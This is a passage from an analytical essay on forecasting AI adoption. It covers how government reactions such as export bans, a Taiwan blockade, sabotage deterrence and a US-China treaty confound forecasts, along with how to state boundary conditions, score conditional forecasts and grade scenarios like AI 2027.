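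*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a similar example about a climate treaty. Traders might bet that emissions are more likely to rise if governments sign the treaty than if they don't. They might expect the treaty to backfire, or they might expect rising emissions to frighten voters into demanding a treaty. In a real market from 2022, which used play money, traders put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks most of that difference probably reflected the danger of the zone itself. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

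The economist Robin Hanson, who has long proposed using such markets to make decisions, considers the problem avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias appears when the decision-maker acts on information that arrived after traders set the price. His remedies are to let insiders trade, to announce the moment of decision just beforehand, or to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, published on Overcoming Bias, he suggests randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved.

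These remedies don't help someone forecasting AI use two years ahead, though they might work for a company considering replacing its chief executive. Governments will learn a great deal about AI in those two years and act on it, and they are unlikely to choose at random whether to ban a model.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* suggests a more practical remedy, which is to run a separate market for each state of the common cause and weight the results. In the example, the common cause is the speed of progress. The forecasts without intervention are 90% and 40%, and giving them equal weight recovers the 65%. Several common causes would require too many markets, since five yes-or-no factors would need 32, and people may not agree on which factors matter. But a forecaster working alone can publish the 90% and the 40%, together with the chance of fast progress.

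### Two readers with the same doubt

Confusing the two versions also makes the overall forecast wrong. Suppose that an intervention cuts the chance of reaching the target to 20%, whatever the speed of progress. AI use then reaches the target in another 70 of the 350 futures with an intervention, and the overall probability is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. A reader who multiplied the published 65% by the 65% share of futures without an intervention, then added the 7 percentage points from futures with one, would get 49%.

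If states act because of AI, the advice that readers can replace a forecaster's estimate of a crossing with their own also has limits. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of intervention at 35%, and two readers both put it at 50%. The first reader agrees with the forecaster about how governments would react but puts the chance of fast progress at 80%, which makes the forecast given no intervention 72%. The second agrees with the forecaster about progress but thinks governments are more likely to intervene against it if it is fast, with a probability of 90%, which makes the same forecast 45%. The first reader should therefore raise the forecaster's figure and the second should lower it, even though both give intervention the same probability.

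That advice works well for a blockade that has nothing to do with AI. For actions prompted by AI, forecasters need to publish how likely governments are to intervene at each speed of AI progress, or readers can't tell which numbers to change.

### Forecasts that provoke governments

Governments may also react to a forecast before the progress it predicts happens. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts as inputs to a system that responds to expectations. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed AI up, but they also make the matter seem urgent to regulators. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. The researchers add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They also warn that a popular narrative may lead to regulation that changes the course of AI in unintended ways.

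In both endings of *AI 2027*, Americans mostly control the future because China has too few chips. One reader asked whether China's leaders, if they believed this, should blockade Taiwan at once, as the only fast way to even out access to chips over the next few years. They would have to weigh the danger of escalation and the chance that AI would develop slowly enough for China's own chip industry to catch up.

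The argument depends on the date in the forecast. The Chinese government would have time to build factories if it expected superhuman AI in 2040, but not if it expected it in 2027. A forecast of early AI could therefore make a blockade more likely, and the blockade could delay the AI. No blockade followed in the year after *AI 2027* came out, but this is weak evidence against the argument because nobody outside Beijing knows whether China's leaders took the scenario seriously. American leaders at least knew of it. Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President Vance among its millions of readers, though that doesn't show that he acted on it.

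If governments react strongly enough, an accurate unconditional forecast has to allow for the effect of its own publication. Suppose the chance of reaching a target is 80% if the government stays out and 20% if it intervenes, and that the chance of intervention equals whatever probability p the forecaster publishes. The true probability is then

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If a forecaster publishes 80%, the true probability becomes 32%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 50%. It is unrealistic for a forecast to have this much influence. If the government reacted a tenth as strongly, the right number to publish would be about 75%, and most readers could ignore the difference between that and 80%.

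The conditional forecast avoids this difficulty, because "80% if the government stays out" is correct whatever the government does after reading it. This is one reason to treat intervention as a boundary condition, even when AI causes the intervention.

### Sabotage as part of the thesis

Some writers make governments' reactions to AI part of their thesis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state came close to AI vastly better than humans at almost everything, its rivals would see a threat to their survival, because the leading state might use such AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort.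 The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes the relationship between the AI powers. They expect it could delay superintelligence.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also predicts that states that fall behind will consider attacking the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues think a stalemate is possible, but this paper predicts war or domination.

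For a forecaster who accepts the theory of mutual sabotage, an attack on a data centre is a predicted outcome rather than a boundary condition. If a state built superintelligence and capable rivals did not intervene, that would refute the theory. In the earlier example, if governments always intervened against fast progress, progress would be slow in every future without intervention, and the forecast given no intervention would fall to 40%. The stipulated forecast would still be 65%, but it would describe fast progress that rivals tolerate, which the theory rules out.

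Deterrence makes "no state action" harder to interpret. If the threat of sabotage works, a government slows its own project and nobody attacks anything. An observer would then record no intervention, even though fear of it had slowed progress.

The theory may not hold for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting a project is impractical, since a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to spies and hackers. A forecaster who relies on the theory is therefore also assuming that AI projects will stay easier to attack than to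 defend.

The effect on deployment depends on what the saboteurs hit. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to permit inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. If this worked, ordinary firms might notice nothing except that new models came more slowly, and the current forecast would still hold. Attacks on power plants could disrupt ordinary firms too, and the forecast might then fail.

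### A treaty as part of the story

Other writers want governments to agree to restrain AI before anyone resorts to sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. It concedes that governments won't adopt the treaty immediately and proposes reaching it in stages.

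The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement year by year. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous lead if America slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint system of regulation. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race and would welcome a tie. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s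 at the level of the best human experts.

In this scenario, states act in response to AI progress, and their actions limit what AI can do much more than how widely people use it. Companies keep selling AI throughout, and Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. A forecaster who cut a forecast of AI use because governments had agreed to slow AI down would have made a large mistake.

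However, the scenario largely stipulates America's good judgement, while it bases China's consent on an account of China's interests. Astral Codex Ten describes America as wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals must behave believably. Stipulating good judgement is reasonable in a recommendation, but the story therefore can't show how likely Washington is to respond this way.

The scenario's writers don't think the plan is very likely to happen. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they first gave it a 3% to 15% chance, and estimated that such an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, those figures give a roughly 2% to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and it works for a decade. Rodriguez and Cox report that by late July 2026 the writers put the chance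 that governments adopt this plan or something like it at 5% to 20%.

### Is a government a single actor?

In the scenario, an alarmed president takes charge of the AI companies, reorganises the country's data centres and commits the United States to a ten-year agreement. Friedman objects in his essay that the country is "not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs Senate consent. In his view, the plan relies on America commanding industry as China can and on China being as open to audits as America is.

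Friedman also sees a problem in the bargain itself. China would agree to it to get access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply, would also bargain for themselves. Friedman concludes that the scenario treats geopolitics as a disturbance around a technical system, when geopolitics would make up the system.

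A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement notes that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it never considers whether the government might take over the AI companies. The commenter argues that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures, and asks for at least a list of the scenario's political assumptions.

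This criticism weakens *AI 2040* more as a forecast than as a recommendation, and *AI 2040* already concedes part of it by giving low odds. It applies equally to the invented example above, in which "governments" intervene with probability 0.6 as if they were a single actor. A better estimate would begin with who can act alone. The Commerce Department stopped a model with one letter, so one or two alarmed officials may be enough for an export order. Congress would have to pass any licensing requirement for business use, and firms that use AI would lobby against it. Rapid deployment would increase the number of such firms, so it could make a ban on ordinary use less likely even as it made officials more anxious.

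### Sorting the two kinds

States also act for reasons unrelated to AI. China claimed Taiwan long before language models existed, and a war over the island could begin because of an election there, a collision at sea or a Chinese leader's impatience. AI adds a motive, since Taiwan makes the chips, but the other motives would remain if AI progress stopped. A war that began for those other reasons would be largely external to any thesis about AI, so a forecaster can fairly treat it as a boundary condition.

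A forecaster can tell the two kinds apart by estimating the chance of the action twice, assuming first that AI does much better than expected and then that it does much worse. If the two estimates are close, the action is external. The table applies this test to four actions, again with invented probabilities. The last column gives the gap between the stipulated and observed forecasts, assuming as before that fast and slow progress are equally likely and that the chance of reaching the target without the action is 0.9 with fast progress and 0.4 with slow progress.

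| State action | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Gap between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | 12% | 8% | 0.6 points |
| Licence for business use of AI | 4% | 0% | 0.5 points |
| American-Chinese agreement to slow AI down | 20% | 2% | 2.5 points |
| Export ban on leading models | 50% | 20% | 5.8 points |

The licence shows why the difference between the estimates matters more than the ratio. It is fully endogenous because AI is its only cause, but it is so unlikely that its absence provides almost no information. A forecaster can list the blockade and the licence as ordinary boundary conditions and ignore the difference between the estimates. For the export ban, the forecaster should either include the government's reaction in the thesis or publish a separate forecast for each speed of progress. The agreement could be treated like the blockade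 and the licence or like the export ban, depending on how much precision the reader needs.

The answer also depends on what the forecast is about. An export ban on leading models is a reaction to what AI can do, so it is endogenous to a forecast of capability. The running forecast depends much less on how good the best model is. The 0.9 and the 0.4 would therefore be much closer together, and most of the 5.8 points would disappear.

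It would be harder to protect a forecast for 2035 with the qualification "unless the government restricts AI", because by then many voters might have lost their jobs to AI. If the chance that the government required a licence for business use were 40% after fast progress and 5% after slow progress, the gap would be almost 6 points, too large for the qualification to be harmless.

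## How is a boundary condition kept from becoming an excuse?

When a forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster can usually point to something a government did in the meantime and claim that the forecast no longer applied. A qualification like "unless the government restricts AI" makes this easy, because it could refer to an export order, a tariff or a pause on new data centres. Psychologists' studies of how experts explain their failures and philosophers' debates about when an exception to a rule is legitimate both help show what a forecaster should write down in advance.

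### What experts say when they are wrong

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock went back to experts after events had confirmed or contradicted their forecasts, including forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. He identified seven defences that experts used when they were wrong. The table shows how someone who predicted that at least 35% of American firms would use AI might apply each defence if the share turned out to be 31%.

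| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I assumed firms would be free to use AI, and regulators never left them alone." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the war with Iran." |
| It almost happened | "One more good model in 2027 would have done it." |
| The timing was off | "We will get to 35% by 2030." |
| The world is too unpredictable | "Nobody can really forecast how technology spreads." |
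| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to prepare for too much AI than too little." |
| The unlikely outcome happened | "I said 70%, and I was unlucky." |

Tetlock pointed out that forecasters can always blame an outside shock when a forecast fails. Every conditional forecast assumes that everything it doesn't mention will stay roughly the same, and something always changes. In a 2007 talk, he described experts explaining away their errors about Gorbachev's rise and the Iraq war in much the same way. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007), he called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people learn nothing from what happens.

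Experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more than those whose forecasts had come true. Hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, used them more than foxes. Tetlock also measured how much each group changed its mind. He had asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and if a rival view was right. Bayes's rule then gives the amount by which their confidence should change. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of that amount and foxes by 59%, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book.

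For example, suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the thesis that AI spreads through cheap tools and imitation. She thinks the share has a 15% chance of falling short of 35% if the thesis is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The share then falls short. Out of 100 such cases, the thesis would be right in 80, and the share would fall short in 12 of those. The thesis would be wrong in the other 20, and the share would fall short in 12 of those too. The thesis is right in half of the 24 cases where the share falls short, so her confidence should fall from 80% to 50%. A typical fox in Tetlock's study would have lowered it only to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 74%.

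According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes also remember their past mistakes better than hedgehogs do. People who misremember a wrong prediction as right see no error to excuse, which is a good reason to keep a written record.

### When is the defence legitimate?

The outside-shock defence is correct when the shock made failure about equally likely whether or not the thesis was true. Suppose a long blockade of Taiwan began in early 2027 and gave the share a 75% chance of missing 35% if the thesis was right and an 85% chance if it was wrong. In the same 100 worlds, the share misses in 60 where the thesis is right and 17 where it is wrong, so the forecaster's confidence should fall only from 80% to 78%.

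The war with Iran would be a much weaker excuse, because AI use kept growing during it. If the war barely changed the 15% and 60% figures, the forecaster should still lower her confidence to about 50%.

She should treat her successes the same way, and claim little support for the thesis if a large subsidy pushed the share past 35%. Tetlock found that experts were much more willing to say they had almost been right than that they had almost been wrong. When he rescored their forecasts with partial credit for their defences, the gap between hedgehogs' and foxes' scores narrowed, but closing it took very generous credit.

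### Other things being equal

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with laws that hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. Economists say that people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things being equal. If nobody can say which other things must stay equal, the law may be consistent with whatever people buy.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed an answer in "When Other Things Aren't Equal" (1995). Each time the law fails, some other factor must explain both the failure and something else. Suppose the price of umbrellas rises and people buy more of them. Rain is an acceptable explanation because it also accounts for the wet streets and full gutters. "A change in taste" is not acceptable if the only evidence for it is the extra umbrella sales.

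A blockade of Taiwan would pass this test as an explanation for low AI use, because it would also show up in Taiwan's export figures, chip prices and shipping insurance premiums. "A hostile political climate" would fail if the forecaster inferred it only from the low AI use.

John Earman and John Roberts objected in "*Ceteris Paribus*, There Is No Problem of Provisos" (1999) that this test lets in absurd laws. One example is the law that round objects conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but the molecular structure of wood explains why, and also explains other things about the ball, such as why it burns. Every exception has an independent explanation, so the law passes the test, but it is worthless because being round does nothing to make an object conduct.

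A forecaster would make the same mistake if he claimed that firms adopt AI because their managers listen to podcasts about it, and blamed each shortfall in adoption on a real tariff, recession or strike. Independent evidence for the tariff does not show that podcasts matter. He also needs evidence that his thesis works when nothing interferes, for example that in calm years it predicted AI use better than a simple trend line did.

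Earman and Roberts accepted "other things being equal" as a hedge when it is shorthand for a list of conditions that someone could write out. They objected to hedges whose conditions nobody could list in full. A forecaster can't list everything that might disturb AI use, but can write a finite list and accept responsibility for everything not on it.

### What to write down in advance

The forecaster has to name each condition before anyone knows whether it will hold. This prevents a search for excuses afterwards, but only if the list is short. Someone who lists forty conditions will probably find that one has failed whenever they need an excuse.

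The condition also has to be observable, so that even someone who dislikes the forecaster would agree on whether it was met. A percentage fall in a published export series is a better condition than "serious disruption to the chip supply", because people could argue about what counts as serious. The measure should ideally be separate from the forecast. If the forecaster inferred a disruption from slow growth in AI use, the same slow growth that proved the forecast wrong would also excuse it.

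Both the forecast and the condition need dates. Otherwise, if deployment was already behind the forecast in the spring of 2028, the forecaster could blame the whole shortfall on a blockade that began that November.

When a forecaster gives the probability that a condition will fail, readers can calculate the overall forecast. This also discourages the forecaster from listing too many conditions. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that at least one will fail, readers can see that the forecast probably won't apply. Without this probability, readers can't distinguish a forecast hedged against almost everything from a firm one.

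Finally, the revision rule requires a forecaster who abandons the old number to offer a new one. Here is a complete entry for one boundary condition of the running forecast. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the 70% and 60% are the same figures as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | At least 35% of American firms answer "yes" to the Census Bureau's question about AI use in any business function, on average over the surveys of November and December 2028 |
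| Date of issue | 1 December 2026 |
| Thesis | AI tools get cheaper and more useful, vendors build them into software that small firms already pay for, and firms copy their competitors |
| Probability | 70% if all the listed conditions hold, and 60% overall |
| Boundary condition | China does not halt most of Taiwan's chip exports before the end of 2028 |
| Evidence of failure | For three months in a row, the value of Taiwan's integrated circuit exports is less than half the average of the 12 months before the fall, and the American government blames Chinese military or coastguard action |
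| Source | Taiwan's Ministry of Finance, or American import statistics if the ministry stops publishing |
| Chance of failure | 10% |
| First revision, within 30 days | The 70% becomes 15% if the fall began by June 2027, 45% if it began in the second half of 2027, and 65% if it began in 2028 |
| Full review, within 90 days | A new forecast of the share, or a new thesis if Washington has begun to allocate computing power |
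| Events that do not count | Military drills, shorter or smaller falls in exports, earthquakes, and falls in demand for chips |
| Evidence against the thesis | A share below 35% at the deadline, or below 30% in December 2027, if all the listed conditions have held until then |

The evidence that the boundary condition has failed includes a cause because chip exports could also halve if the AI boom collapsed. Customers might find that AI tools were not worth the money, vendors would cancel their orders, and Taiwan's exports would fall without any Chinese naval action. The thesis would then be wrong, but if the entry listed only export figures, the forecaster could blame the failed boundary condition instead.

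The check in December 2027 means that earlier evidence still counts if a blockade begins later. At the slow pace of 0.40 points a month, the share would be just over 30% by then. If it is only 27% and a blockade begins the next month, the forecast for 2028 no longer applies, but the December shortfall is still evidence against the thesis.

Any fixed threshold will sometimes give an unfair result. If exports fell by 40% for a year, the condition would still hold, although vendors might run short of chips. If the forecast then failed, the forecaster could point to the shortage, and readers might believe her, but the failure would stay on her record.

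### Triggers and trip wires

In their RAND review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to set explicit, observable triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI systems substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. But the researchers warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response.

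They give several reasons for the warning about trip wires. People find it hard to specify capability thresholds in advance and argue about their significance once a system crosses them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. This history is weak evidence about trip wires, though, because it doesn't show what would have happened if governments had committed in advance to act at those thresholds.

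The two pieces of advice are consistent if a trigger requires people to think again but does not dictate what they do next. A government might promise to review its plans within a month of some threshold without promising to close any data centres. However, two of the reasons for caution apply to reassessment triggers as well. If experts can't agree on whether AI has automated 50% of AI research, they also won't agree on whether the review is due. (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, with researchers directing and revising it, so the difference in emphasis may not be deliberate.)

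An automatic rule is safer for a forecast than for a policy. If a forecaster changes 70% to 15% and the blockade ends a week later, she can simply publish another number, but a government that has seized data centres can't easily undo the damage. The sample entry therefore makes the first revision automatic and leaves the full review to judgement. The automatic number may be crude, but the rule keeps the forecaster from waiting to see what happens before deciding what she would have predicted.

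### How to score a forecast that may not apply

Forecasting platforms annul a conditional question if its condition isn't met, much as conditional prediction markets refund bets. This is fair to the forecaster, who made no claim about what would happen in that case.

Cancelling forecasts when a boundary condition fails can hide a poor record. Suppose a forecaster publishes ten forecasts, each with a probability of 80%, and six come true. Her average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. If a boundary condition failed in three of the four unsuccessful cases and readers drop those three, she has six successes out of seven and a score of 0.13, which makes her look like a good forecaster.

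Her new score may be fair if all three conditions really failed and if she would also have cancelled any correct forecast whose condition failed. Even so, anyone who relied on her ten forecasts was wrong four times. She should publish her score with the number of forecasts she cancelled and how they turned out.

A forecaster who has given all the probabilities can also let readers score the whole forecast. In the running forecast, suppose as before that there is a 25% chance that at least one condition fails, a 70% chance of reaching 35% if none fails, and a 30% chance of reaching it if any does. These give a probability for each of four possible outcomes. A standard penalty is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower scores are better.

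| Outcome | Probability | Penalty | Result if the forecast is simply cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold, and the share reaches 35% | 52.5% | 0.64 | Scored as a success |
| All conditions hold, and the share misses | 22.5% | 1.49 | Scored as a failure |
| A condition fails, and the share reaches 35% | 7.5% | 2.59 | No score |
| A condition fails, and the share misses | 17.5% | 1.74 | No score |

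The penalty can also be split by type of error. If a condition fails and the share misses, 1.39 of the 1.74 comes from giving the failure only a 25% chance, and 0.36 comes from the forecast of what would follow (the parts sum to 1.75 because of rounding). A reader who cares only about the forecaster's knowledge of business software can ignore the 1.39.

One result is very little evidence of how good a forecaster is, whatever the scoring rule. The running forecast will produce a single result in December 2028, so the forecaster needs many similar entries, on other countries, industries and dates, before anyone can judge whether the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

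### What central banks publish

Central banks have long experience with conditional forecasts. The Bank of England's published projections of growth and inflation assume paths for energy prices, government spending and the Bank's own interest rate. The interest rate path comes from financial markets and is not the Bank's prediction. The committee that sets the rate sometimes says it thinks the markets are wrong.

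In November 2022 the Bank of England assumed that its interest rate would rise to about 5.25% in 2023. On that assumption, it projected that the economy would keep shrinking until the middle of 2024 and that inflation would be 1.4% at the end of 2024. Its rate-setting committee said it expected to raise the rate by less than the markets thought. The rate did reach 5.25% in August 2023, but Britain had only a short, shallow recession, and inflation was about 2.5% at the end of 2024.

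The projection may have missed, even though the condition held, because wholesale gas became much cheaper than the Bank had assumed. Since the Bank published its assumptions, economists can check this explanation by putting the actual gas prices into the model and seeing how much of the error disappears. Economists at the European Central Bank have done similar exercises, and in 2022 they attributed most of their recent errors in forecasting inflation to energy prices.

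The same method works for the running forecast. At the middle pace of 0.69 points a month, the share would reach about 42.5% in December 2028. Suppose a tariff on chips halves growth for a year and the share reaches only 31%. The tariff accounts for about 4 points of the 11.5-point shortfall, or about a third, and leaves more than 7 points unexplained.

This calculation assumes that the forecaster's model is right about how strongly a tariff affects growth. If she chooses the size of that effect after seeing the result, she can make the tariff explain all 11.5 points. She needs to publish the model along with the condition, as the sample entry does with its rule for revising the 70%.

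After inflation in Britain reached 11.1% in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and forecasters had done about as badly. He recommended that staff draw attention to large forecast errors, especially those that did not come from surprises in the assumed paths. Outside shocks can't explain those errors, so the Bank can learn the most about its model from them.

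Bernanke also recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which showed the uncertainty around each projection as widening bands of colour. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its main projection, one with weaker demand and one with more stubborn inflation. They help readers see how the Bank might react to different events, but readers can check the reasoning in a scenario only if events resemble it. Because the Bank gave no probabilities, they also can't tell whether it thought those events were likely.

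### Grading a story against events

Scenarios rarely come with the probabilities and thresholds of the sample entry, but some contain enough dated numbers for a fair test. In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates how fast each quantity moved as a share of the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, which the group later revised to "more like 75%".

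The group reported clear misses and did not blame any of them on governments or other outside shocks. It had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored only 74.5%. It had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now thinks the lead was two months at most. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

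The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had started from a wrong estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. In reply to a reader, it explained that a study by the research organisation METR, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, had not yet come out when it made the estimate. This is a good explanation because anyone can read the study, but the estimate still counts as a miss.

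The overall grade depended on choices that the group made afterwards. It averaged over categories of prediction to get 65%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI systems can do. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves the group used. The original graph had shown the wrong curve. The group published these alternatives, so readers could see how much its choices affected the results.

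The verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace carries less weight. The group concedes that some of these predictions were already true when the story came out. It also gave itself credit for predicting that companies would update their models "frequently", but one reader objected that the group had never defined that word.

The group uses its grade for pace to produce new dates, which makes the grade more than an excuse, though it can look like Tetlock's timing defence because it assumes that the story is right but slow. At 65% of the original pace, AI's progress from automating programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If nothing like this has happened by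 mid-2030, the revised forecast will have failed too.

The group could have made the test stricter by saying in advance what grade would refute the story. Its method allows that events may take an entirely different course, but sets no threshold for deciding that they have. Almost any upward trend matches a predicted one at some pace, so a grade of 20% might still be read as a slow version of the same story.

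### When a scenario partly comes true

Vadrevu (2026), in *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios*, draws a much weaker inference from events. Banks use stress tests to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. Vadrevu tests a portfolio of seven stock market indices under three scenarios: a war in West Asia, severe climate damage, and the collapse of an AI bubble followed by strict regulation. In each scenario, share prices fall over a year by amounts Vadrevu chose. For example, the S&P 500 falls by 35% in the war scenario and 45% in the AI scenario.

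The main result is the "stressed value at risk", a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely in such conditions. It is 2.22% in the war scenario, 2.16% in the AI scenario and 2.10% in the climate scenario. Vadrevu notes that the usual tests, which compare predicted losses with actual ones, don't apply because the scenarios have no actual returns. Vadrevu then points out that two scenarios have partly come true, with a real conflict in West Asia and the European Union's AI law coming into force, and calls this "external validation" of their design.

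A war did occur, which shows that the scenario was plausible. But the conflict and the AI regulation were both already under way when Vadrevu wrote the paper, and it gave no earlier probabilities or dates for them. Broad scenarios also easily come partly true. If each of the three had an even chance of doing so, there would be a 50% chance that at least two would. The third scenario did not occur, and this didn't count against the method, so it is hard to see what result would count against it.

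The paper's contribution is an estimate of losses, and the outbreak of a war does not make that estimate any more accurate. The average value at risk the paper reports for ordinary conditions (2.575%, from Vadrevu's earlier work) is higher than its figure for any of the three crises, which is not reassuring. The conclusion also cites as support that the two scenarios with real counterparts have the highest and third-highest losses. The paper's own results rank them first and second, but neither ranking would show that the losses are the right size.

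If the war happened as described, Vadrevu could test the scenario by comparing a year of actual returns with the falls it assumed, including 45% for Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. If Hong Kong shares rose that year, the estimate would be wrong.
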